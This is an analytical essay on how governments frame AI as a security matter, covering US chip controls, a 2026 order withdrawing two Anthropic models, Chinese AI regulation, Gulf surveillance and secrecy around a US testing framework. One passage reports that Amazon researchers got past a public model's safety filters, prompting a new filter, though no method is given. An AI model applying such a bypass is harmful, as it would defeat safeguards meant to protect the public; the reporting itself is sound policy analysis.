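BIS issued the chip controls several weeks before ChatGPT appeared and more than seven months before the 2023 extinction statement, so public alarm about AI could not have caused them. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already described AI as a contest with China and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines. This timing fits the idea that framing among officials and experts helped bring about the controls. But the same framing continued while the government loosened the controls in 2025 and tightened them in 2026, so it cannot explain those changes.

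Commercial pressure explains the loosening better. *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025) describes how Nvidia and Microsoft pressed the Trump administration to overhaul the chip rules, while Anthropic defended the rules with stories of smugglers hiding chips among live lobsters. The government's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue also suggests that it was weighing money against security. The tightening in November 2026 followed reports that Nvidia's best chips were reaching Chinese companies despite the controls. The security framing seems to have made the controls possible, but it doesn't seem to have determined how strict they were.

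The administration most likely changed course in 2026 because a model could now find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Until that spring, the administration had mostly used the race with China as an argument against regulating AI. It was still using the same language in June, when Trump's order promised to enhance "our global AI dominance". The change ran against commercial interests. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the withdrawal threatened the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, was also a major investor in Anthropic.

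Capability does not explain why the Commerce Department singled out these two models, since other companies' models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and the government reportedly had no plans to control them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Officials may instead have been concerned that Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities behind its filters, which the older models did not. Anthropic's own warnings may also have contributed. It had limited Mythos to selected partners because of what attackers might do with it, so a flaw in the public version probably looked worse to officials than the same flaw in a model released without such a warning. If so, the security framing influenced the decision, and much of that framing came from Anthropic.

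These explanations are compatible, and the public record is not enough to distinguish between them. If officials tested another company's model before they sent the letter and found the same abilities, the feud becomes a much more likely explanation.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

Rita Floyd's Just Securitization Theory sets conditions for treating something as an emergency. Something that deserves protection must face a real threat to its survival, so a sincere but mistaken fear is not enough. The actor must intend to deal with that threat, not use it as a pretext. The expected harm must be smaller than the expected good, and the measures must look like the best option. The June withdrawal is a good case for applying these conditions because both sides have given detailed accounts of it.

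A defender of the export controls could point to what officials knew on 12 June. A model with extraordinary hacking abilities had been on public sale for three days, and someone had already found a way past its filters. Nobody could be sure how many of the model's abilities the method would unlock. If it unlocked all of them, hostile intelligence services could immediately use them against power grids and banks, and no later order could undo the damage. Switching the model off was easy to reverse. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and an unnamed official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

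The danger was also credible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already treated the circumvention of a public model's safeguards as a plausible national emergency, though its example was biological weapons. It urged the government to agree in advance on what would trigger a response. The episode led Anthropic to build a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and to agree to give the government earlier access to future models. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the administration's record, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

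A critic would reply that the reported threat was not real. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, down to Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them. The government left all of these models available, so attackers could still do everything the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A security executive quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* thought the information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. The critic would add that the order cut off a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel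 Anthropic from the Pentagon.

Hegseth's remark does not prove that the Commerce Department, which made the decision, had a bad motive. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that the government was worried about powerful models in general, although it treated OpenAI more gently. The test results are more damaging to the government's case because they show that the reported bypass was minor, though they can't show that officials should have known this within hours of hearing about it. The results come from a company with a great deal of money at stake, but the government has published no evidence against them.

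Suspending Fable 5 for a few days while experts checked the report could therefore have been a reasonable precaution, though it would not meet Floyd's first condition if the threat was never real. Including Mythos 5 is much harder to justify. The Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters, whereas Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Unless the government had undisclosed evidence against those organizations, withdrawing the model weakened the defences that the order was supposed to protect. Lutnick exempted trusted American partners on 26 June, but he could have done so in the first letter.

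## How authoritarian states make AI a security matter

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick needed a statute to make Anthropic withdraw its models, and a judge might have overruled him. China's leaders face no comparable obstacle because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts. This is a problem for securitization theory, which assumes that an audience can refuse consent and that emergency measures break ordinary rules. If rulers don't need consent and already use harsh powers routinely, it isn't obvious why they would argue that anything threatens survival.

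### Why rulers without voters still argue

Vuori first argued in 2008 that authoritarian rulers still need legitimacy and obedience. They can't watch everyone, so they depend on officials, soldiers and company managers to carry out orders willingly enough for the orders to work. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* adds that a government that acts on a threat without justifying itself may lose trust and support, and that using force can look like weakness once a revolution is over.

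Security talk in authoritarian states can work even if listeners don't believe it. Vuori draws on Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, who described socialist states where the official ideology no longer inspired anyone but still limited what people could say in public. Governments there needed people to behave as if they believed. Similarly, officials and citizens can learn from security talk which subjects have become dangerous.

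Vuori also adapts the idea of extraordinary measures. A measure is extraordinary if it goes well beyond what the same government usually does, even if its usual response would be illegal in a democracy. A totalitarian state may treat every issue as political, but not every issue as a matter of survival. The Chinese government might send a local official to deal with a complaint about a broken road, but it sent the army against the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989.

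This makes the theory usable in China, but it is harder to tell whether securitization has succeeded where people may appear to agree out of fear. Applause is weaker evidence than behaviour the government can't easily compel, such as a province spending its own money on the new priority instead of relabelling an old project.

### What "security" protects in China

The theory's idea of security also comes from Europe. Nyman (2023), in *Towards a global security studies*, traced the Chinese idea through 140 speeches, laws and policy documents from 1926 to 2022 and found two lasting differences from the idea Western scholars usually start from. First, the referent object is the party-state. In a democracy a government can lose power while the state survives, but the Chinese Communist Party controls the government, the courts and the armed forces, and its leaders regard a threat to its rule as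 a threat to the country. Second, many of the threats are internal, and they have included political dissidents throughout the period.

Under Mao Zedong, officials used the label "counter-revolutionary" for much of what other governments called a security threat. Mao's collected writings and speeches run to more than 20 million characters, yet *Chinese Macrosecuritization* counts fewer than 70 uses of the modern word for security on formal occasions. Mao wanted continuous revolution, and the word suggested keeping things as they were. His successor Deng Xiaoping wanted stability so that the economy could grow, and officials gradually replaced the language of counter-revolution with that of national security.

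In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a new concept of national security covering 11 areas, from the military to culture. The list had grown to 16 by the time Nyman wrote, and later official lists include AI as a separate area. Political security, meaning the Party's hold on power, is the foundation for the rest. The concept also requires officials to prevent problems before they happen. Nyman describes the result as permanent securitization, with security commissions at every level of government down to village committees.

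To support her point about internal threats, Nyman notes that China has spent more on domestic security than on external defence since 2011. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many European countries have also spent more on police, courts and prisons than on their armies. The documents are more convincing. The 2015 National Security Law defines security as the relative absence of domestic or international threats to a list of things, the first of which is the state's power to govern. A Chinese official who calls AI a security matter could therefore mean a foreign threat, such as an American weapon, or a domestic one, such as a chatbot's answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

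### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese writers took it from Japanese early in the twentieth century and at first used it for things such as miners' lamps that would not ignite gas. It still has this everyday sense in the term for a hard hat, *anquan* hat, and on factory signs about putting *anquan* first, but it also appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security.

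China's 2017 national AI plan says the country must ensure the *anquan, kekao, kekong* development of AI, and Xi has repeated the phrase since. Translators usually write "safe, reliable and controllable", which an engineer might take to mean that a system works as intended and its operators can shut it down. But *anquan* can also be translated as "secure", and "secure, reliable and controllable" recalls rules that China's banking regulator issued in 2014. Those rules told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology, using the same Chinese words. American companies understood this to mean equipment that Chinese officials could inspect and foreign governments could not exploit, and they protested until the regulator suspended the rules.

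Readers who hope for cooperation with China may therefore find a shared concern about accidents in its AI plan, while those who expect rivalry find a demand for technological independence. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* takes the second reading further, describing the Party's aim as AI that agrees with its ideology and tightens its grip on power. The Chinese text may support all these readings at once. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 *anquan* (safety or security) risks that companies must test for in generative AI, systems that produce text or images. They include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination by sex or age, theft of trade secrets, and unreliable answers in medical services. Translators can best choose between "safety" and "security" by checking which harm the document goes on to name.

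### A call to local governments and companies

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) makes the best-known argument that China has been securitizing AI. Zeng examined the official discourse, whose central text is China's 2017 AI plan. The plan says that China should make AI a national strategy because its national security and competitive position have become more complex. It also describes AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, because AI can help the authorities detect changes in what groups think and feel.

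Zeng argues that the central government uses this language to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. An old anxiety about technology and the Party's need to stay in power make the appeal easier. Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers with better weapons humiliated their country for a century after the Opium War of 1839–42. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* notes that the technology company Huawei has a campus 19 miles from the beach where officials burned the opium. AI can also help keep the Party in power through surveillance and economic growth. Özdemir (2025) similarly reads the 2017 plan as a means of strengthening both the regime and national sovereignty. Zeng adds that competition with the United States has reinforced the trend.

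This securitization is unusual because the government mainly wants people to do more; for example, it wants a mayor to build a data centre and a professor to change research topics. In the textbook cases, a government wants permission to suspend a right or use force. The Copenhagen School would probably call the 2017 plan a securitizing move at most, since it gives AI priority without clearly breaking any rule. Zeng also warns that if the appeal to security makes the industry more inward-looking and nationalistic, Chinese companies may lose the foreign partners and customers they need to lead the world.

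It is hard to tell whether the security language is what mobilizes local officials, who could also expect money from Beijing and a better chance of promotion if they backed AI. These rewards may have been enough, since provinces have also rushed into electric cars, which leaders seldom present as a matter of survival. Interviews with local officials, or a comparison of industries with similar subsidies but different amounts of security language, would help separate the two explanations.

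### Plans that began in the provinces

Zeng's own earlier work, *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), contains the strongest evidence that economic aims came first. It disputes the common picture of a grand strategy directed from Beijing. In 2015 and 2016, before the national plan appeared, 14 provinces announced a total of 20 AI plans. After 2017, many of them modified these plans and presented them as a response to the central government's call, which could bring in central funding. The national plan's measures of success were also economic, with targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030.

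The count of provincial plans is probably too high. Zeng's main example, a plan from Guangdong, is about "intelligent manufacturing", which can mean little more than robots in factories. A plan's local origin also does not prove that the central government lacked control. Wu (2025) quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who says that Chinese officials often let local governments experiment while top leaders decide which experiments spread.

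Zeng's two arguments are more compatible than they first appear. If local governments think mainly about growth rather than Beijing's geopolitical goals, Beijing would need to mobilize them, and appealing to national survival is one way to do that.

Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that power has since shifted towards the central government. He draws on "fragmented authoritarianism", the view that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among ministries, provinces and companies. In his account, this bargaining worked while China could buy the technology it needed abroad. When the United States began to cut off advanced chips, central planners decided that local subsidies would not be enough and took closer control of the most exposed parts of the industry. China had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but the estimated share in 2024 was about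 30%. Bartley describes the result as a hybrid, with central control over strategic technology and local competition elsewhere.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, also finds that planning is increasingly centralized, with artificial general intelligence as a top priority. The direction of change is therefore plausible, but Bartley's evidence for its timing and cause is weaker. He dates the shift to 2022 and illustrates it with two central government documents, from July 2021 and the summer of 2022. Both predate the American chip controls of October 2022, though earlier American sanctions on Huawei could still have influenced them. Bartley also cites a July 2025 speech in which Xi criticized local governments for reckless and duplicated investment, which shows that Xi wanted more control but didn't yet have it.

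Bartley calls this tightening of central control "securitisation." A government can centralize an industry just to reduce waste, so his account needs to show that leaders justified the change by citing a threat and that others accepted this justification. The American restrictions do make such a justification easier to believe, because a foreign cutoff of China's chips was only a possibility in 2015 but had happened by late 2022.

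### ChatGPT as a threat to ideology

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but its release in late 2022 alarmed Chinese officials. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, identifies fears that China might be losing the technological competition and that a chatbot might weaken the Party's control over ideas. Censors can block a search engine's results one page at a time, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question and may have learned from foreign texts that no censor checked. CSIS's *A Reshaped World*, a translated article by scholars at China's Huaqiao University, similarly connects leadership in AI to national power and control over information.

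The two fears called for different responses, since strict rules would protect ideology but slow down the companies trying to catch up. The government responded with the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or harms the country's image. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

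Under the 2024 technical standard, a company preparing such an assessment must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should not answer. It must also answer nearly all the questions on another list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the registration process.

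The rules also changed in the companies' favour before they took effect. A draft published in April 2023 would have required an assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public and made companies guarantee the truthfulness of their training data. The final version narrowed the assessment requirement, softened the one on training data, exempted research and internal use, and promised equal emphasis on development and security. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how far ahead or behind China thinks it is and how its economy is doing. The 2023 changes fit this pattern, since China was behind and its economy was weak.

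These rules set lasting tests and thresholds, so they fit risk-based securitization better than an emergency. But above all they protect the Party's authority, which would not be a legitimate aim of product regulation in a democracy. Zeng adds that the anxiety shifted to the United States when the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

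### Emergency planning and the law since 2025

China has no single AI law. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it governs AI through national plans, rules for particular uses, technical standards, and older laws on data and cybersecurity. The parts of this system that deal with emergencies and national security have gradually come to cover AI.

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that mentions AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Two months later Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Neither step declared an emergency, and planning for one does not imply that it is approaching. Wasil and colleagues had urged the US government to prepare for AI emergencies in much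 the same way.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, puts AI into a national security statute for the first time. Its AI article is mostly about promoting the technology. It commits the state to supporting basic research, training data and computing infrastructure, while improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Another new article places all cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and Xi's concept of national security. The AI article creates few specific duties for companies, so it mainly gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules.

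The five-year plan of March 2026 has a similar balance. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the draft combined safe and orderly development with AI Plus, an initiative to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that this was the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, describe AI's new role as "a central driver of national modernisation". The 90% target suggests that the government does not see AI mainly as a danger.

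Economic aims seem to come first in most of China's official AI plans, but the plans are weak evidence of the government's priorities because Chinese doctrine treats growth as part of security. Decisions in which growth and security conflict are better evidence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The companies wanted the chip, so a government concerned only with the fastest growth in AI would have let them buy it. Officials may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, which is partly an economic motive, but the case suggests that they will accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States later.

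Chinese writers sometimes choose a different referent object for foreign readers. Li Yan, who works at a Chinese state think tank, responded in English to Anthropic's Mythos model in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li warned that the concentration of power in a few technology giants might intensify geopolitical competition, and presented China as a constructive force for humanity's well-being. This concern for humanity may still be sincere, since Chinese technical guidance also discusses people losing control of AI. But an analyst would need to read both the English essay and the 2023 rules to see that Chinese sources present both humanity and the Party as needing protection.

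### Surveillance as modernization in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies follow a second pattern, in which officials say much less about threats. *Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the management of very large events in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Seloom argues that these governments combine modernization with keeping the regime in power. AI helps with both, since it makes the rulers look modern and gives them tools such as predictive policing and face recognition. Over time, measures that might once have seemed exceptional become routine administration.

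At the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar, the organizers watched eight stadiums from a single control centre, using about 15,000 cameras with face recognition. They presented the system as good event management, and much of it was. Crowds can be deadly. In 2015, a crush near Mecca killed at least 769 pilgrims by the official count and more than 2,000 by the Associated Press's. But officials can use the same system to find a lost child or a critic of the government, and once it is in place, they can keep using it without declaring an emergency.

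"Smart city" programmes apply the same reasoning to ordinary streets. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* reports that governments promote them as ways to improve public safety and efficiency, and that the Gulf states' ethical guidelines for AI exempt security uses. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for national security, but other laws and courts in Europe still limit what security agencies may do. The UAE's 2021 data protection law, by contrast, does not cover data held by the government.

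AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* likewise treats the UAE's industrial policy for AI as a security regime, although the strategy it examines includes chronic disease prediction and driverless transport. The description fits some of the technology, but it could make every government computer count as a security measure. A hospital's diabetes model belongs in the analysis if the police can use its records, and otherwise probably does not.

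The Gulf cases fit the Paris School's account of routine better than the Copenhagen School's account of speech. They also raise the problem of ordinary rules again. Seloom describes exceptional measures becoming normal, but if no rule ever stopped the police from identifying everyone in a street, a camera network doesn't bypass one. The measure may still be exceptional compared with what people there were used to, or with rights the government has formally recognized. Researchers need to say which comparison they mean and show what the practice was before.

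Gulf rulers also have less control over their technology than China's rulers do. Seloom points to their dependence on foreign suppliers and on chokepoints that other countries control. The most advanced AI chips come from American companies, so Washington can attach security conditions to a Gulf government's modernization plans. A ruler who buys a surveillance system for security may become more dependent on a foreign government.

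### Other authoritarian governments

China and three Gulf monarchies are an unrepresentative sample of the world's authoritarian states because all four have capable administrations and enough money to build or buy advanced AI. A poor military regime may want the same surveillance but lack reliable electricity, and a ruler who mainly fears a coup may care more about watching a few hundred officers than a whole population. Russia and Iran, which have both faced severe sanctions, might share China's fear of dependence but not its ability to do anything about it.

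Scholars also chose these countries because their governments are ambitious about AI, so the studies leave out authoritarian governments that treat it as ordinary business software or hardly think about it. Vietnam would be a useful comparison. Like China, it has a ruling communist party that fears foreign ideas, but its AI industry is much smaller and it is not competing with the United States for leadership. If Vietnamese officials wrote about chatbots as Chinese officials do, the political system would probably explain more than the rivalry does. If they wrote mainly about jobs and exports, the rivalry would look more important.

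These cases also cannot show that authoritarian rule causes the pattern. France allowed software to analyse surveillance video for the 2024 Olympics, though without face recognition and for a limited trial period. Large events may therefore encourage new surveillance under many kinds of government, and the political system may matter more for what happens to the surveillance afterwards.

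## Where the politics of AI security is visible and where it is hidden

Neither France nor Qatar hid its surveillance systems. Reporters toured Qatar's control centre before the World Cup, and the French law allowing software to analyse video at the Olympics was public. But French opposition legislators voted against that law and asked the Constitutional Council to strike it down, and nobody in Qatar had a comparable way to object.

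As a working definition, political visibility is how far people outside government can see that a security measure was a choice, who made it and on what grounds. Contestability is how far they can oppose that choice without punishment and with some chance of changing it. A government can publicly announce a ban and jail its critics, which makes the ban visible but not contestable. A purchasing rule known only within one ministry has little visibility, even if a court has the power to strike it down. But people can rarely oppose a measure they don't know about, so contestability usually depends on some visibility.

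One hypothesis is that liberal democracies tend to hide the politics of AI security by presenting security choices as technical necessities, while authoritarian governments state their political aims openly but prevent opposition. *From Securitization to Securitism* (Śliwiński, 2026) makes the claim about democracies, describing a permanent state of "managed insecurity" run by experts, bureaucrats and private companies. Its examples, such as Google's data collection and Amazon's monitoring of its workers, come mainly from the United States, Britain and the EU, so they can't show that democracies do this more than authoritarian states. Evidence that democracies often state their political aims openly, or that authoritarian governments rely on technical language just as much, would count against the hypothesis.

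### Experts and acceptable risk

Governments can hide a choice by treating it as a question for experts. In 2021 the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute published two reports on AI. *Algorithms and Terrorism* examined how terrorists might misuse it, and *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* advised police and counterterrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia. The two bodies found no concrete evidence that terrorists intended to use AI, but thought it "prudent to assume" that they were aware of it. Of the 27 experts they consulted, 12 thought terrorists were very likely to use AI maliciously and 15 thought it somewhat likely. Experts also rated the likelihood of three invented scenarios on a five-point scale. A drone swarm that kills an activist scored 2.8, and a bombing that relies on fake passports scored 3.8.

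A scholar who coded the language of both reports argues that such numbers make speculation look like measurement, and that the UN bodies also made political questions look technical. They discussed discrimination and mass surveillance, but mainly as challenges for authorities to overcome through better data, anonymization and human oversight, not as possible reasons not to use the technology.

The criticism is partly right, because 27 invited experts can't tell a government how much privacy its citizens should give up to prevent an attack. But the UN bodies admitted how little evidence they had and labelled the scenarios fictional. They also wrote that any limit on rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, the ordinary standard in human rights law. Their guess about terrorists was reasonable too. In 2025 US authorities said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California had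 used an AI chat program to research explosives. The study covers only the reports' language, so it doesn't show that any government adopted a measure because of the reports.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) asks who decides how much risk from military AI is acceptable. If software recommends targets to an air force, engineers can measure how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, but they can't determine from those measurements how many mistakes are tolerable.

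Khlaaf and Myers West take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found the study of risk. Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that letting experts make the decision is a mark of autocracy. He recommended limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. Safety engineers have similarly precise requirements. The strictest grade of one common standard allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies, by contrast, have set goals such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or defining the term. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies set the limit themselves because society has not agreed on one, and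 that they use the race with China to justify a looser limit.

Their account of nuclear history is too generous. Until the mid-1970s, a single US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Starr was an engineer proposing a number. They also dismiss much of the testing of AI models' capabilities as speculative, which is harder to defend now that models can find and exploit software flaws. But their point about who should decide doesn't depend on either claim.

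### The framework that nobody may read

Secrecy makes such decisions harder to correct. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that company secrecy protects the developers of military AI while classification protects its users, so outsiders may be unable to see how a system works or what it does.

President Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models before release is public, but the framework that puts it into practice is not. The week after he signed it, officials told the government's main AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that in August officials told a handful of companies that the government would not publish the framework either.

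Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records on 7 August and then sued. The government first responded with 132 pages that revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The government cited grave damage to national security, companies' confidential information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

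The letter came with a list of the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the document covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were approving early users five weeks before the date on the framework.

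Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Details of how the government tests a model's hacking ability could help attackers, and a list of early users might show hostile governments whom to spy on. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts secrecy for dangerous details but not for the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model. Secrecy about the legal authority is the hardest to justify, because knowing which statute officials rely on would not help anyone attack a power grid, and the public can't judge whether officials are exceeding their powers without knowing it. In CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

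### Choices made by agreement

Voluntary arrangements, like the limited first release of GPT-5.6, can hide a choice from the public even when nothing is classified. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or reveal who took part. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. Companies can lack information too. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms not included in the August briefing would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them.

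Contracts can also hide the politics of AI security. When a police force buys software that scores people by risk, the most important decision may be a setting in the program or a clause that the supplier treats as a trade secret. Śliwiński notes that governments gave companies much of their Covid-19 data work through emergency contracts, which often bypassed the usual purchasing rules. Anthropic also wanted contract terms that limited military uses of its models, and those limits became a public issue largely because the company and the Pentagon fell out.

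Voluntary cooperation does not have to be secret, though, so the secrecy of 2026 was a separate choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had relied on developers' cooperation for years while publishing information about what their models could do. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving the centre's power.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

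Lawmakers can also exclude an activity from the rules, as they did with purely military and national security systems in the EU's AI Act. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, see this as reflecting how the EU handles defence, which its member states largely control. Lawmakers debated the exclusion in public and wrote it into the Act, so the choice itself is highly visible.

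Agencies' activities under the exclusion are much less visible. Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition software to a border force and an intelligence service. The border force generally must meet the Act's requirements for documentation and human oversight, but the intelligence service does not, and outsiders may never learn that it has the software. Whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose, which the agency using it usually knows best.

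Other laws still apply. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how Moscow's police used the metro's surveillance system to identify Nikolay Glukhin after his one-man protest in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this use of face recognition had violated his rights. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but the ruling is a precedent for the countries that remain, including every EU member. However, people have to know about a system before they can challenge its use in court, so the exclusion can still prevent such cases.

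### Do governments mean the same thing by safety?

The language of official texts is another place to look for political aims. Guo and Zhang compared texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China for the period 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They do not say how many texts they used. They built a network for each government by finding terms that occur within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. Their measure of association for two terms, x and y, is:

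NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of all 15-word stretches that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always occur together.

| | Best-connected term | Terms closest to "safety" | What Guo and Zhang think the government regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
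| EU | High risk | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | A product to certify |
| United States | Risk | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | A system to optimize |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Infrastructure that must not disturb social order |

Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things. If they are right, governments that sign a joint declaration on AI safety may agree on little beyond the word "safety".

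Some of these results look fragile given the paper's own counts. The European finding is fairly solid, because "health" occurs 83 times. But each use of a word normally falls into 15 overlapping stretches of text, and only 15 stretches of the American texts contain "robustness" and only 15 contain "reliability". Each word seems to occur just once, so a single sentence could have produced the finding that American officials think of safety as an engineering problem. By the same arithmetic, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts. "Right" is also one of the best-connected terms in the American texts, so they are not purely technical.

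Schmid and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion after analysing 31 documents published between 2015 and 2023, 11 of them Chinese, 11 American and 9 European. Two researchers each coded half. Schmid and colleagues found that all three governments presented AI as a tool for meeting people's needs, treated its risks as manageable, and saw it as a military capability. A Chinese report envisioned AI as a "super assistant", while a White House report warned that avoiding AI because of its possible harms could be just as problematic as the harms. Schmid and colleagues argue that such visions give governments "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, even if the resulting competition makes them physically less safe.

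The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Schmid and colleagues used broad categories, such as hopes for prosperity and military strength, which almost any government shares. Guo and Zhang looked at newer texts, some of them detailed rules, where differences between legal systems are more likely to appear. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge some differences, such as the EU putting more weight on human oversight while China connected ethics with technical security.

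The similarities are a problem for the hypothesis, because if Chinese documents also treat AI's dangers as problems that better engineering will solve, technical language is not unique to democracies. China's rules for chatbots combine political and technical language by stating the Party's political aims and then turning them into pass rates for test answers. Guo and Zhang's results give the hypothesis some support, because the Chinese texts openly link security with stability. But the European texts are just as open about a political aim, the protection of fundamental rights.

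### Four measures compared

The table compares one measure from each place. The Chinese example is a registry where, since March 2022, large platforms have had to file details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Gulf example is the exemption for government data in the United Arab Emirates' data protection law.

| Measure | Is the decision-maker named? | Are the reasons public? | Who can object? | Can it be reversed? |
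|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework, 2026 | Yes for the order, only partly for decisions about each model | The general aims are, but not the criteria or the legal authority | Companies can decline to take part, and anyone can criticize it or sue for records | Yes, by the president or Congress |
| EU exclusion of national security, 2024 | Yes, the European Parliament and the member states' governments | Yes, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states | Legislators, voters and campaigners, though people affected by an excluded system need another law | Yes, by a new law, though member states would probably resist |
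| China's algorithm registry, 2022 | Yes, the Cyberspace Administration of China | In general terms, but not for each security review | Companies can lobby, but public critics risk punishment | Yes, by the regulator or the Party's leaders |
| UAE exemption for government data, 2021 | Yes, the president issued the law | The law gives none | Hardly anyone, since the national assembly only advises | Yes, by another decree |

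Four examples can't represent four political systems, but they show that the type of government does not by itself determine how open it is about its reasons. A Chinese platform can read the registration rule it has to follow, while an American company that missed the White House briefing could not read the voluntary framework it was expected to join. The last two columns need careful reading because, although all four measures are reversible, in China and the UAE the people who can reverse them are the rulers who made them or answer for them.

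The democracies differ more clearly from the other two states in who can object. In Europe, a newspaper can criticize the national security exclusion and a party can campaign to narrow it. Critics of the UAE's exemption have no comparable protection, and voters can't replace the rulers who issued the law.

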